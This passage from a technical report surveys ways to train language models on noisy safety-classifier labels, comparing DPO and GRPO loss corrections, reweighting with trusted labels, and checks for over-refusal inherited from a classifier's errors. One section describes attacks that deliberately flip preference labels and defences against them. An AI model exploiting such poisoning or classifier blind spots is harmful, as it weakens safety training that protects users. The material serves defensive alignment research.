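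Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, apply the same idea to loss functions. Let ℓ(safe) and ℓ(unsafe) be the losses that a model's prediction would receive under each label. The corrected loss is

[(1 − a) · ℓ(unsafe) − b · ℓ(safe)] / J (if flagged)

[(1 − b) · ℓ(safe) − a · ℓ(unsafe)] / J (if passed)

Averaged over the classifier's errors, this equals the loss under the true label.

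The correction increases variance. The variance of ẑ is a(1 − a)/J² for a safe response and b(1 − b)/J² for an unsafe one. With Llama Guard 3's rates these are 0.15 and 0.05, but with ShieldGemma's (a = 0.10, b = 0.50) they are 0.56 and 1.56. Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee also weakens as J shrinks, because one term in their error bound is proportional to 1/J.

They also describe a simpler method that only changes how much each label counts. If a response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the classifier flags it with probability (1 + a − b)/2. A second model trained to predict the flags should therefore use that probability as its threshold instead of 0.5. The threshold is 0.54 with Llama Guard 3's error rates and 0.30 with ShieldGemma's. On an artificial dataset, both methods classified more than 88% of examples correctly even though 40% of the training labels were wrong. But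 moving a threshold isn't enough for DPO, because the strength of a preference matters as well as its direction.

### Backward and forward corrections

Patrini and colleagues (2017), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend the approach to any number of classes, using the transition matrix of error rates. Their backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of this matrix, which for two labels gives the formulas above. Their forward correction changes the prediction instead. If a model gives a response probability p of being unsafe, the classifier should flag it with probability a + Jp, and the loss compares this number with the actual verdict:

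−log(a + Jp) (if flagged)

−log(1 − a − Jp) (if passed)

Both corrections lead to the right value of p given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but they can behave very differently when data is limited. If ℓ is the usual logarithmic loss, the backward-corrected loss for a flagged response equals the ordinary loss minus b/J times the model's log-odds of harm. A model can therefore lower this loss without limit by memorising the flag.

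The forward loss never falls below zero. For a flagged response, it also never exceeds −log a, which is 2.1 with Llama Guard 3's rates. If the model is already confident that a response is safe, a flag hardly changes the model, because the formula accounts for the classifier flagging 12% of safe responses.

### Corrections for preference pairs

Corrections for DPO usually replace a and b with one flip rate, ε. Let m be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, and let p = σ(m). Ordinary DPO minimises −log p.

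Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

conservative loss = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

This is a form of label smoothing, a common way to prevent overconfidence. For a single pair, the loss is lowest at p = 1 − ε, and widening the gap past that point raises the loss.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the backward correction instead:

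robust loss = [−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

The robust DPO loss differs from the conservative one only in the divisor and one sign, but it has the opposite effect. Suppose one response is always better than another, and 40% of the labels are flipped, so the better response wins 60% of the recorded comparisons. Ordinary DPO fits p = 0.6. Robust DPO moves towards the correct value, p = 1. Conservative DPO guards against overconfidence but does not undo the flips, and it fits p = 0.52, as if the labels had been flipped a second time. With β = 0.1, ideal training then multiplies the odds of the better response by 58 under ordinary DPO, but by only 2.2 under conservative DPO.

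More generally, if a response wins a share w of the recorded comparisons, robust DPO fits

p = (w − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

provided that w lies between ε and 1 − ε. Outside that range, the robust loss has no minimum.

Chowdhury and colleagues also give the forward version, −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]. They correctly object that its average over the flips differs from the loss on clean labels, but it has its minimum at the same p as the robust loss and cannot fall below zero. They don't test it in their experiments.

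For a simplified class of models whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

In the main robust DPO experiment, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews from the first 20 tokens, and a sentiment model scored how positive each continuation was. The researchers built 12,000 pairs of continuations whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them, flipping each label with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO earned an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO earned 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used PPO, the robust version again did best, with 0.94, but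 the conservative loss (0.87) beat the ordinary one (0.78).

These were ideal conditions, with random flips at a known rate and no close pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, where the flip rate is unknown. They tried four values of ε, and 0.1 worked best. As judged by GPT-4, training Llama 2 7B improved its win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51% with robust DPO, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with conservative DPO.

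### Losses that need no flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues avoid having to know ε by changing the shape of the loss. Their method, SymPO, uses a symmetric loss, meaning one for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is constant. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − p. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, its average becomes

(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp = ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − p)

The flips add a constant and shrink the rest, so the minimum stays where it was.

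The method does not preserve the strength of a preference. If a response wins a share w of the comparisons, the average sigmoid loss is w − (2w − 1)p, which is lowest at p = 1 whenever w is above one half, even if w is only 0.51. Nishimori and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the learned rewards put responses in the right order and that the trained model earns more true reward on average than the reference model. In theory, a slight preference that arose by chance or from a consistent classifier error also grows without limit. In practice, the push toward p = 1 is proportional to 2w − 1, so it is weak when w is close to one half.

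The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the chosen response in one pair, assuming ε = 0.1. Each column corresponds to a different value of p, the model's current probability that the chosen response wins.

| Loss | p = 0.05 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Robust (backward) | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
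| Forward | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The conservative loss lowers the model's confidence once it is too high. The robust loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every push, including those from flipped pairs, and relies on correct pairs outnumbering flipped ones. The forward and sigmoid losses give little weight to a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction. This helps if the label is wrong, but it makes the model's confident mistakes harder to correct.

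All of these methods treat label flips as accidents. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who chooses up to K labels to flip. In the simplified models that Chowdhury and colleagues also studied, flipping a pair's label changes its gradient (the direction and size of its push on the model's parameters) by a fixed amount, βv, where v is the difference between the features of the two responses. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do. The paper's Trim-K method removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, and Soft-Trim-K gives such pairs less weight.

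With N pairs in total, the trimmed data's average gradient differs from that of the full clean data by at most

(bias from removing the pairs) + K · δ / (N − K)

where δ is the largest possible damage from a single remaining pair. Yang and colleagues also give a formula that limits the bias. However, one of its terms is the combined damage of the K worst pairs divided by N, which is already the most that K flips could do to ordinary DPO. The fully calculated guarantee is therefore never better than the one for doing nothing, and trimming helps only if the actual bias is well below its limit. Yang and colleagues say that their theory does not rank methods. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker had flipped mainly high-damage pairs.

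A guarantee that covers any pattern of flips, even flips chosen by an attacker, would also cover a classifier's content-dependent errors. But a classifier may make too many errors for Trim-K to work well. If a third of 10,000 pairs are wrong, Trim-K discards a third of the data, and thousands of wrong pairs may remain. Trim-K also selects pairs for removal without using the verdicts. A refusal and a detailed harmful answer probably have very different features, so trimming could remove many of the most useful pairs.

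### The wrong correction for classifier-made pairs

These results about pairs all come from researchers who proposed one of the methods. Developers who build pairs from a classifier's verdicts also face the problem that no single value of ε describes their data.

With Llama Guard 3's error rates and 20% of responses unsafe, only 0.6% of the kept safe–unsafe pairs are reversed, but a third of all kept pairs are spurious. Robust DPO does not correct for the spurious pairs, and at ε = 0.006 it adds less than 0.01 to each push, which makes it almost identical to ordinary DPO.

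Suppose the developer instead has people check a sample of pairs, finds that 34% are not right, and sets ε = 0.34. The robust loss then has a minimum only for comparisons in which the winner's share is below 66%. Safe responses win 99.4% of the kept safe–unsafe comparisons, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, by about one unit for each unit of m. Counting a spurious pair as half an error lowers ε to 0.17, but the loss still has no minimum for these comparisons because 99.4% is far above the new limit of 83%.

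(Perfect labels also make the best gap infinite, but the loss then levels off at zero, and training slows down by itself.)

The overcorrection also strengthens preferences that should not exist. If responses with bulleted lists win 53% of the spurious comparisons by chance, robust DPO with ε = 0.34 fits a preference of 59%. With β = 0.1, ideal training then multiplies the odds of a list by 44, instead of the 3.3 that would result from fitting 53%. In the invented example of harmless requests on alarming subjects, refusals win 98% of the surviving pairs against helpful answers. The robust loss pushes that preference towards infinity, so the correction would increase over-refusal.

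Conservative DPO fails in the other direction. With ε = 0.34, it reduces the lead of safe over unsafe responses from 5.2 to 0.66. If β = 1, about 11% of responses stay unsafe, compared with 0.14% under ordinary DPO.

### Correcting each response instead of each pair

The errors occur in verdicts on single responses, so a developer can correct them before forming pairs. The derivation below is this report's own and starts from the unbiased label of Natarajan and colleagues.

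Take two responses, y₁ and y₂. With perfect labels, the developer would train the model to prefer y₂ exactly when y₁ is unsafe and y₂ is safe, which is when z₁(1 − z₂) equals 1. Replacing each true label with its estimate gives a weight for each order:

weight for preferring y₂ over y₁ = ẑ₁(1 − ẑ₂)

weight for preferring y₁ over y₂ = ẑ₂(1 − ẑ₁)

The training loss is the DPO loss for each order, multiplied by that order's weight and summed over all sampled pairs. This includes pairs whose two verdicts agree (ties), which the developer would normally discard.

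| Verdicts | Preference | Weight | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passed, one flagged | Passed response | (1 − a)(1 − b)/J² | 1.197 | 2.81 |
| One passed, one flagged | Flagged response | ab/J² | 0.007 | 0.31 |
| Both passed | Each order | −a(1 − b)/J² | −0.163 | −0.31 |
| Both flagged | Each order | −b(1 − a)/J² | −0.050 | −2.81 |

The tied pairs are needed to offset the spurious ones. Llama Guard 3 gives two safe responses different verdicts 21% of the time, and those pairs get positive weights. The other 79% of the time, the verdicts agree and the weights are negative. As a result, the average weight for each order of two safe responses is exactly zero. For a safe and an unsafe response, the right order gets an average weight of 1 and the wrong order 0. The weights don't depend on the base rate q, so the developer doesn't need to know it.

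However, the negative weights let the loss for a tied pair fall without limit as the model separates the two responses, in either direction, so a model that memorises individual pairs can lower its loss by learning preferences that have no basis. The weights also rely on the errors being independent. If the verdicts on two safe responses have a correlation of 0.5, each order has an average weight of −0.07 instead of zero.

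A symmetric loss removes both problems. Because ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is constant, the weighted loss simplifies to

(ẑ₂ − ẑ₁) · ℓ(m) + a term that does not depend on the model

where m is now the lead of y₁ over y₂. If a and b are the same for all responses, a tied pair has ẑ₂ = ẑ₁ and drops out, and every other pair has a weight of 1/J. The correction then only rescales the loss. A developer who trains with a sigmoid loss on the ordinary kept pairs has in effect already made it, and random spurious pairs add only variance. Correlation between the two verdicts no longer matters on average, since the formula contains a difference of two labels and no product.

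When the error depends on content, the developer needs a separate error rate for each kind of response. Suppose again that the classifier flags 5% of helpful answers to alarming but harmless requests and 0.1% of refusals. Using a = 0.05 for the answers and a = 0.001 for the refusals makes the average of ẑ zero for both, which removes the bias towards refusing. Using an overall rate of a = 0.12 for both would make things worse with the DPO loss. The average weights would be −0.10 for preferring the refusal and −0.15 for preferring the answer, so the loss would have no minimum, and a model starting from indifference would drift towards refusing.

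None of the experiments in this section tests these weights. They involve known flip rates for pairs or corrected rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Corrected rewards in reinforcement learning

When the classifier's verdict is the reward, the same correction replaces the reward v, which is 1 or 0, with (v − b)/J, which averages 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones. If the error rates are constant, this correction has no effect under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes b, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes J.

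El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) show in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors multiply GRPO's average gradient for a prompt by J · σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards without errors and σ̃ is the standard deviation with them. With Llama Guard 3's error rates, this factor is 0.74 if 20% of the responses to the prompt are unsafe, but only 0.34 if 2% are. Errors thus weaken training most on prompts that the model already handles well. To avoid this, the proposed method estimates σ by subtracting the variance due to errors from the observed variance, and divides by that estimate instead of σ̃.

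In small groups, dividing by the estimated σ can amplify the effect of a false positive. Suppose a group contains eight safe responses and Llama Guard 3 flags one. Errors alone would produce almost all of the variance in the rewards, so the estimate of σ is small. Dividing by it changes the flagged response's advantage from −2.65 to about −6.2.

For Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies the reward part of the gradient by 1/J. A developer could get the same balance between the reward and the KL penalty by lowering β to Jβ.

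El Mansouri and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics problems. With Dr. GRPO and randomly flipped rewards (a = 0.40, b = 0.30), the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 62.2% to 68.3%. Training on correct rewards gave 74.3%. They also used real reward models as judges, estimating a and b on about 1,500 calibration examples. Half of these were correct answers with the numbers altered to make them wrong. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B, from 52.5% to 59.2%. The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B trained with ordinary GRPO.

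| Judge | a | b | Uncorrected | Reward corrected | Reward and σ corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.32 | 0.22 | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.39 | 0.02 | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues argue that correcting the reward alone should make no difference in GRPO, yet one result fell by 3.7 points when they did this. They take the drop to confirm that σ needs correcting too. Differences between runs or in the software are a more likely cause, and they could also account for gains of two or three points. In another test, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards but only 65.7% with correct ones. The researchers suggest that their correction also regularises training, which helps the model generalise. But the correction can at best restore the average gradient of the run with correct rewards, so this result too may reflect variation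 between runs.

The error rates add further uncertainty. El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives the worst-case sample size for estimating J to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence. It is about 1,240 safe and 1,240 unsafe labelled responses if J is 0.84, and about 5,500 of each if J is 0.40. Wrong answers made by altering numbers may also be easier or harder to detect than a model's own mistakes, in which case b would be wrong however large the sample.

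*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops backward and forward corrections for rewards. The backward correction needs both error rates. The forward correction needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers, which corresponds to a. One rate can be enough because the corrected reward v − (1 − a) averages 0 for good responses and −J for bad ones. The gap between these averages is correct up to a scale factor, and calculating the reward doesn't require b.

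According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimated the rate of false rejections during training by sending about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected to a small model for a second opinion. In a test where the checker's false rejections depended on the format of the answer, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over the rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues applied both corrections after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

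For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be to have a better judge check a tenth of the flagged responses. This would keep the estimate of *a* up to date as the model changes, but it would not reveal harmful responses that the classifier passes.

### When correct error rates are not enough

Zhu and Kang (2026) tested the forward correction independently in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers, and gave the correction the true error rates. Neither the correction nor four other modified versions of GRPO consistently beat ordinary GRPO on the same data, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct answers.

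Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced the wrong reference answers itself, so they were not random. Zhu and Kang had removed 16.4% of an earlier dataset because those supposedly wrong answers were correct. A model trained on its own wrong answers is rewarded for repeating mistakes it already tends to make. When every reference answer was wrong, the model's average reward was 149% higher than with correct ones.

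The error rates on individual problems explain why the correction failed. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct solution, so a = 1 on that problem. It also accepts some share b of the wrong solutions, so J = 1 − 1 − b = −b, which is negative if the model ever gives the listed answer. On problems with a correct reference answer, J is close to 1. If b is 0.3 on the half of problems with wrong reference answers, the average J is 0.35. Dividing by it makes training nearly three times as strong on all problems, including the half where training moves the model in the wrong direction.

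The same can happen with a safety classifier that misjudges a whole subject. If it flags every safe answer about medicine doses and misses some harmful ones, J is negative on that subject, even if the overall J is 0.84. The developer would find this only by measuring error rates for that subject separately, and would have to know to check it.

Zhu and Kang found a similar result with ordinary human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, they were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind, and one did significantly worse than without it.

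## Using a small set of trusted labels to repair the data

When a classifier misjudges whole subjects, no single error rate describes its mistakes, so a developer has to repair the data instead of correcting the loss function. The developer can discard doubtful pairs, give them less weight, have people relabel some responses, or collect enough trusted labels to estimate the classifier's bias and subtract it. Each option takes more effort than the one before.

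### Discarding doubtful pairs

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with 92,840 response pairs from two public datasets that developers often use for safety training, PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each response safe or unsafe under a written policy, then kept only the 10,931 pairs (12%) in which the chosen response was labeled safe and the rejected one unsafe.

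| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response judged unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response judged safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 | 3,969 |

Most of the discarded labels were correct by the criteria their annotators used. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two responses, and the safer response can still be harmful. In one pair, a user asks how to hide a licence plate to get free petrol. The chosen response suggests putting the plate in the boot, while the rejected one offers no help. Pairs of harmful responses can teach a model to give milder harmful answers, but not safe ones. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" often means less helpful. In one pair, the rejected response refuses to reveal a senator's home address, while the chosen one is willing to.

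Kumar and colleagues took three open models with their safety training removed and trained them on the cleaned pairs. With ordinary DPO, the average share of harmful responses on three test sets fell from 92% to 22% for Llama 3 8B, from 89% to 38% for Qwen3 8B and from 74% to 10% for Yi 1.5 9B. The models refused at most 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The paper's own method, which trains on easy pairs before hard ones, cut the average across models from 23.5% to 9.9%. Both methods used the same cleaned data, so this second gain comes from the training method.

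Nobody trained on the uncleaned pairs, so the effect of the cleaning is unknown. The nearest comparison uses 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, each matching a response that people had labelled safe with one they had labelled unsafe. After ordinary DPO on this larger set, 72% of Llama's responses and 59% of Qwen's were still harmful. The trained models ranked only 63% and 61% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 89% and 86% on the cleaned data. This suggests that clean labels matter more than the number of pairs, but the BeaverTails pairs came from only 4,617 prompts, and each result comes from a single run.

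The filter, GPT-4o-mini, also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 100 model responses that it had passed and 100 that it had flagged. They found 13 harmful responses among those passed and one safe response among those flagged. Misses put harmful responses on the chosen side, and they do the most damage when nearly all the candidates are harmful. Suppose GPT-4o-mini flags 1% of safe responses and misses 5% of harmful ones. Since it flagged 82% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, about a quarter of those it passed would be harmful. If it misses 10%, about half would be. Kumar and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models, so the tests could have missed the same kinds of harm as the filter.

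### Telling a wrong label from a hard one

Some methods look for wrong labels without a second classifier, by checking how well each label fits what the model has learned. *ROPO* (2024) alternates between training the model and removing the pairs with the highest loss. Its loss function reduces the influence of uncertain pairs, which makes the model less likely to memorise wrong labels. The method then samples new responses to make up for information lost with the discarded pairs.

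A pair can have a high loss because its label is wrong, or because the label is right but the pair is unusual. Filtering by loss therefore works only if correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar pairs. When the classifier errs consistently, the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones. In the invented example of harmless requests on alarming subjects, about 50 surviving pairs favour a refusal and one favours a helpful answer. A model that has learned to prefer refusal has a loss of about 0.02 on each of the 50 and about 3.9 on the other, so the filter would remove the only pair that favours answering.

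*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes another method, PerpCorrect, which uses the difference in perplexity between the two responses to look for wrong labels. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The method works only if this difference separates wrongly ordered pairs from correct ones. Stock refusals are highly predictable, so a pair that wrongly favours one may look like a correct pair.

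Reweighting keeps every pair but makes some count for less. Suppose one response should beat another with probability p, but wins a share w of the recorded comparisons. Qu and colleagues show that weighted DPO learns the correct preference if

(weight of labels for the first response) / (weight of labels for the second) = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [w/(1 − w)]

In the refusal example, both responses are safe, so p is one half if only safety counts. The recorded odds are 53 to 1 in favour of refusing, so a label that favours refusing should count 1/53 as much as one that favours answering. If the classifier's errors always favour the refusal, w is 1 and no weights can balance the labels, because none of them favour answering.

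The developer doesn't know p, so meta-reweighting learns the weights from a trusted set. It trains the model with the current weights, checks the result against the trusted pairs, and adjusts the weights to improve the match. Qu and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions this gives the same result as training on clean labels. However, every kind of pair must have some chance of entering the trusted set, because a set with no medical questions cannot correct errors about medicine. For any given pair, the chance of being included must also not depend on the true label.

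PACMR-DPO replaces the trusted set with a consistency check. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then adjusts the weights so that the model keeps its confident preferences when a prompt is reworded. This can reveal labels that make the model's preferences unstable. But if a classifier flags every answer about doses of medicine, the model's preference against such answers will be just as stable as a correct one.

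The experiments flipped labels only at random. With 30% of the labels flipped in a set of dialogues, PACMR-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 74% of comparisons, and a version with clean trusted labels did so in 73%. The learned weights separated correct labels from flipped ones well when few labels were flipped, but poorly when many were. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

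*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats wrong labels and hard labels as separate cases. In the first, every label has the same chance of being flipped, while in the second, labels become less reliable as the two responses get closer in quality. The method reweights individual tokens (words or parts of words), because a rejected response can still contain good passages. In theory, a token should get less weight the more likely its pair's label is to be wrong and the more strongly the token affects the model. For close pairs, the paper guarantees an improvement only if the labels are less certain than the model's own predictions. A classifier with a fixed threshold always gives the same input the same label, so its labels don't show this uncertainty.

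### Spending 1,000 human labels

If neither the model nor a second classifier can identify the wrong labels, people have to look for them, and which errors they find depends on which responses they check. The invented pool of 100,000 responses from earlier has 1,200 false flags and 970 misses. Suppose these errors are spread as follows, where a verdict is uncertain if its stated harm probability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

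| Group | Responses | False flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident flags | 2,000 | 600 | – |
| Uncertain verdicts | 4,000 | 600 | 270 |
| Confident passes, harmful prompts | 10,000 | – | 600 |
| Confident passes, other prompts | 84,000 | – | 100 |

The next table shows how many errors of each kind people would find on average with 1,000 labels.

| Labels spent on | False flags | Uncertain misses | Confident misses |
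|---|---|---|---|
| Random responses | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| Uncertain verdicts | 150 | 68 | 0 |
| Confident passes | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Confident passes on harmful prompts | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| A mixture | 90 | 27 | 24 |

Checking uncertain verdicts finds by far the most errors, but it finds none of the confident misses that form the blind spot. Passing uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, as one of the rewards in the Jev study did, has the same limitation. Checking confident passes at random is hardly better than checking all responses at random, because 94% of responses are confident passes. The developer has to narrow the search to passes where harm is likely, such as responses to harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues' check of responses to safety-test prompts supports this, since 13 of the 14 errors were among the responses that GPT-4o-mini had passed.

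In the mixture, 400 labels go to uncertain verdicts, 400 to confident passes on responses to harmful prompts, and 100 to each of the other two groups. This finds fewer errors than checking only uncertain verdicts, but it covers every kind of error. The developer can also weight these labels to estimate a and b, which isn't possible with labels on uncertain verdicts alone.

Relabelling corrects only the responses that people actually read. Correcting the 60 confident misses in the table would still leave 640 in the data. The labels are more useful if they reveal a pattern. If 40 of the 60 misses concern one subject, the developer can review or discard every response on that subject that the classifier passed. Small blind spots may still go unnoticed. If a blind spot contains 100 of the 100,000 responses, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

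### Subtracting the classifier's bias

Trusted labels can also correct the training loss without anyone having to identify the pattern. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a large set of N pairs with labels from an AI judge and a smaller set of n pairs with labels from both the judge and people. Their first method, debiased DPO (DDPO), uses the small set to estimate how much the judge's errors distort the loss, and subtracts the result:

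loss = average of ℓ(judge's label) over the N pairs − average of u · [ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label)] over the n pairs

Here ℓ is the DPO loss. The weight u is 1 if the same model wrote the responses in both sets. Otherwise, u is the probability of the two responses under the model that wrote the large set's responses, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the small set's.

When the judge and the human agree, the term in brackets is zero. When they disagree, it equals −m, where m is the trained model's lead for the response the judge preferred. Subtracting −m adds m to the loss, so every disagreement pushes the model away from the judge's choice. The developer does not need to know the judge's error rate, and the errors can depend on content. However, a model that memorises the disputed pairs can lower this loss without limit, as it can with robust DPO.

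DDPO assumes that a person prefers one response in every pair, but the two responses in a spurious pair are equally safe. A developer could count such a tie as half a vote for each response, which changes the added term from m to m/2. In the refusal example, this cancels out the classifier's preference for refusing, so the ideal model is indifferent between refusing and answering.

This cancellation depends on how many such pairs the trusted set contains. If they make up 2% of the data, 1,000 trusted pairs will include 20 of them on average. If the set happens to include only 16, the model will still favor refusing, by 60% to 40%. With β = 0.1, ideal training would then multiply the odds of refusing by about 49. This is still a large error, though far smaller than the factor of 53 to the tenth power without any correction. If the set includes 24, the model will favor answering by the same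 margin. Sampling a fixed number of trusted pairs of each important kind would avoid this variation.

Xia and colleagues prove that the trained model's average true reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

(1/β) · [√(d/N) + √(dν/n) + √ν · (error in u)]

where d measures the flexibility of the model and ν is the rate at which judge and human disagree. The middle term shows what the judge contributes. If ν is 0.1, then 1,000 trusted pairs reduce this part of the error as much as 10,000 would if ν were 1. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the trained model can represent the true reward, and that no relevant response has a negligible probability. It also requires disagreement to be rare on individual pairs, and a classifier that is always wrong about one subject doesn't meet this condition. The subtraction is still correct on average for that subject,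 provided that the trusted set covers it.

In most experiments, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. In one experiment, the wrong labels came from a small language model that agreed with a larger one 62% of the time. The researchers treated the larger model's labels as correct. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, according to an automatic judge.

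| Task | Wrong labels | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Random flips | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue | Small model's errors | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

DDPO recovered 77% to 92% of what was lost to random label flips, but only 60% of what was lost to the small model's errors, the only errors in these experiments that could depend on content. The experiments didn't measure safety, and because no run used only the trusted fifth of the labels, they don't show whether the other four-fifths added anything.

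The second method, DIPO, avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption. During training, it estimates how often people would prefer the new model's responses to the reference model's. The judge compares new responses, and the trusted pairs supply a correction, weighted by how likely the new model is to write the responses in those pairs. These weights can become extreme. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes 131 times as likely. DIPO limits the weights to a fixed range, which keeps training stable but can bring back some of the bias.

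Xia and colleagues prove that with enough data, DIPO estimates preferences more accurately than human labels alone would. But the proof requires the estimated preferences to approach people's as the data grows, and those of a fixed classifier with a blind spot never do. DIPO beat its uncorrected online counterpart in every test. When the wrong labels came from a language model, though, a simpler offline method without the correction did better at the higher of two temperature settings, winning 74.6% of its comparisons, while DIPO won 67.8%.

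### Choosing comparisons when the judge is biased

Trusted labels can also guide which comparisons to give the judge. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that a judge can look unbiased on a reference sample and still be biased on the comparisons a developer selects. For example, a judge that is too strict about medicine and too lenient about finance may be right on average across the reference sample, but not across the selected comparisons if most of them are about medicine.

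The NAOD method assumes that the judge's log-odds of preferring a response equal people's log-odds plus a deviation that depends on features of the pair. It selects comparisons that reveal people's preferences after accounting for this deviation, prioritising preferences that would change the model's behaviour. If the deviation could match any possible change in people's preferences, only human labels would help.

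Du and colleagues tested NAOD with 17 judges on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot responses. Each test used 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The main measure was regret, the loss from acting on the learned preferences instead of reference preferences fitted to human votes. Average regret, in thousandths, was 8.86 before any new labels. It fell to 1.99 with NAOD and 4.88 with random selection, but selecting the most uncertain comparisons raised it to 13.42, so uncertainty can be a poor guide to which comparisons to label.

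NAOD predicted people's choices barely more accurately than random selection did (58.27% versus 58.22%). It also needed 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn the form of the judges' deviations, and the budgets don't include these comparisons. In simulations with too few earlier comparisons, NAOD did worse than a simpler method that ignored the deviation when selecting comparisons. A developer with only 1,000 trusted labels may therefore be better off with random sampling within chosen groups.

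## Checking the trained model for errors inherited from the classifier

None of these repairs removes every error, so a developer still has to test the finished model. The classifier that supplied the training labels can't do this, because it would pass the same kinds of harmful responses it missed when labeling, and it would also pass needless refusals because they are safe. A model that inherited both kinds of error could therefore still get a nearly perfect safety score.

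### Four checks

The easiest check is to measure refusals on harmless prompts, such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench, before and after training. A rise alone doesn't show that the classifier is at fault, because training on correct refusals also causes over-refusal. The developer can get better evidence by comparing the rise across subjects. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of safe answers about medicines but only 1% of those about locks. If the refusal rate on harmless questions then rises by 20 percentage points for medicines and 3 for locks, false flags are a likely cause, provided that the training data contained similar numbers of correct refusals on both subjects.

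A model can also get worse without refusing. Lee and colleagues tested 15 Llama checkpoints trained with Jev's probability as the only judge score in the reward, and all 15 lost to the original model on ordinary instructions. Results often varied more between checkpoints from one run than between rewards, so testing several checkpoints is worthwhile. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which uncorrected reward errors in mathematics training cut a small Llama model's score on a science test from 73.9% to 43.9%.

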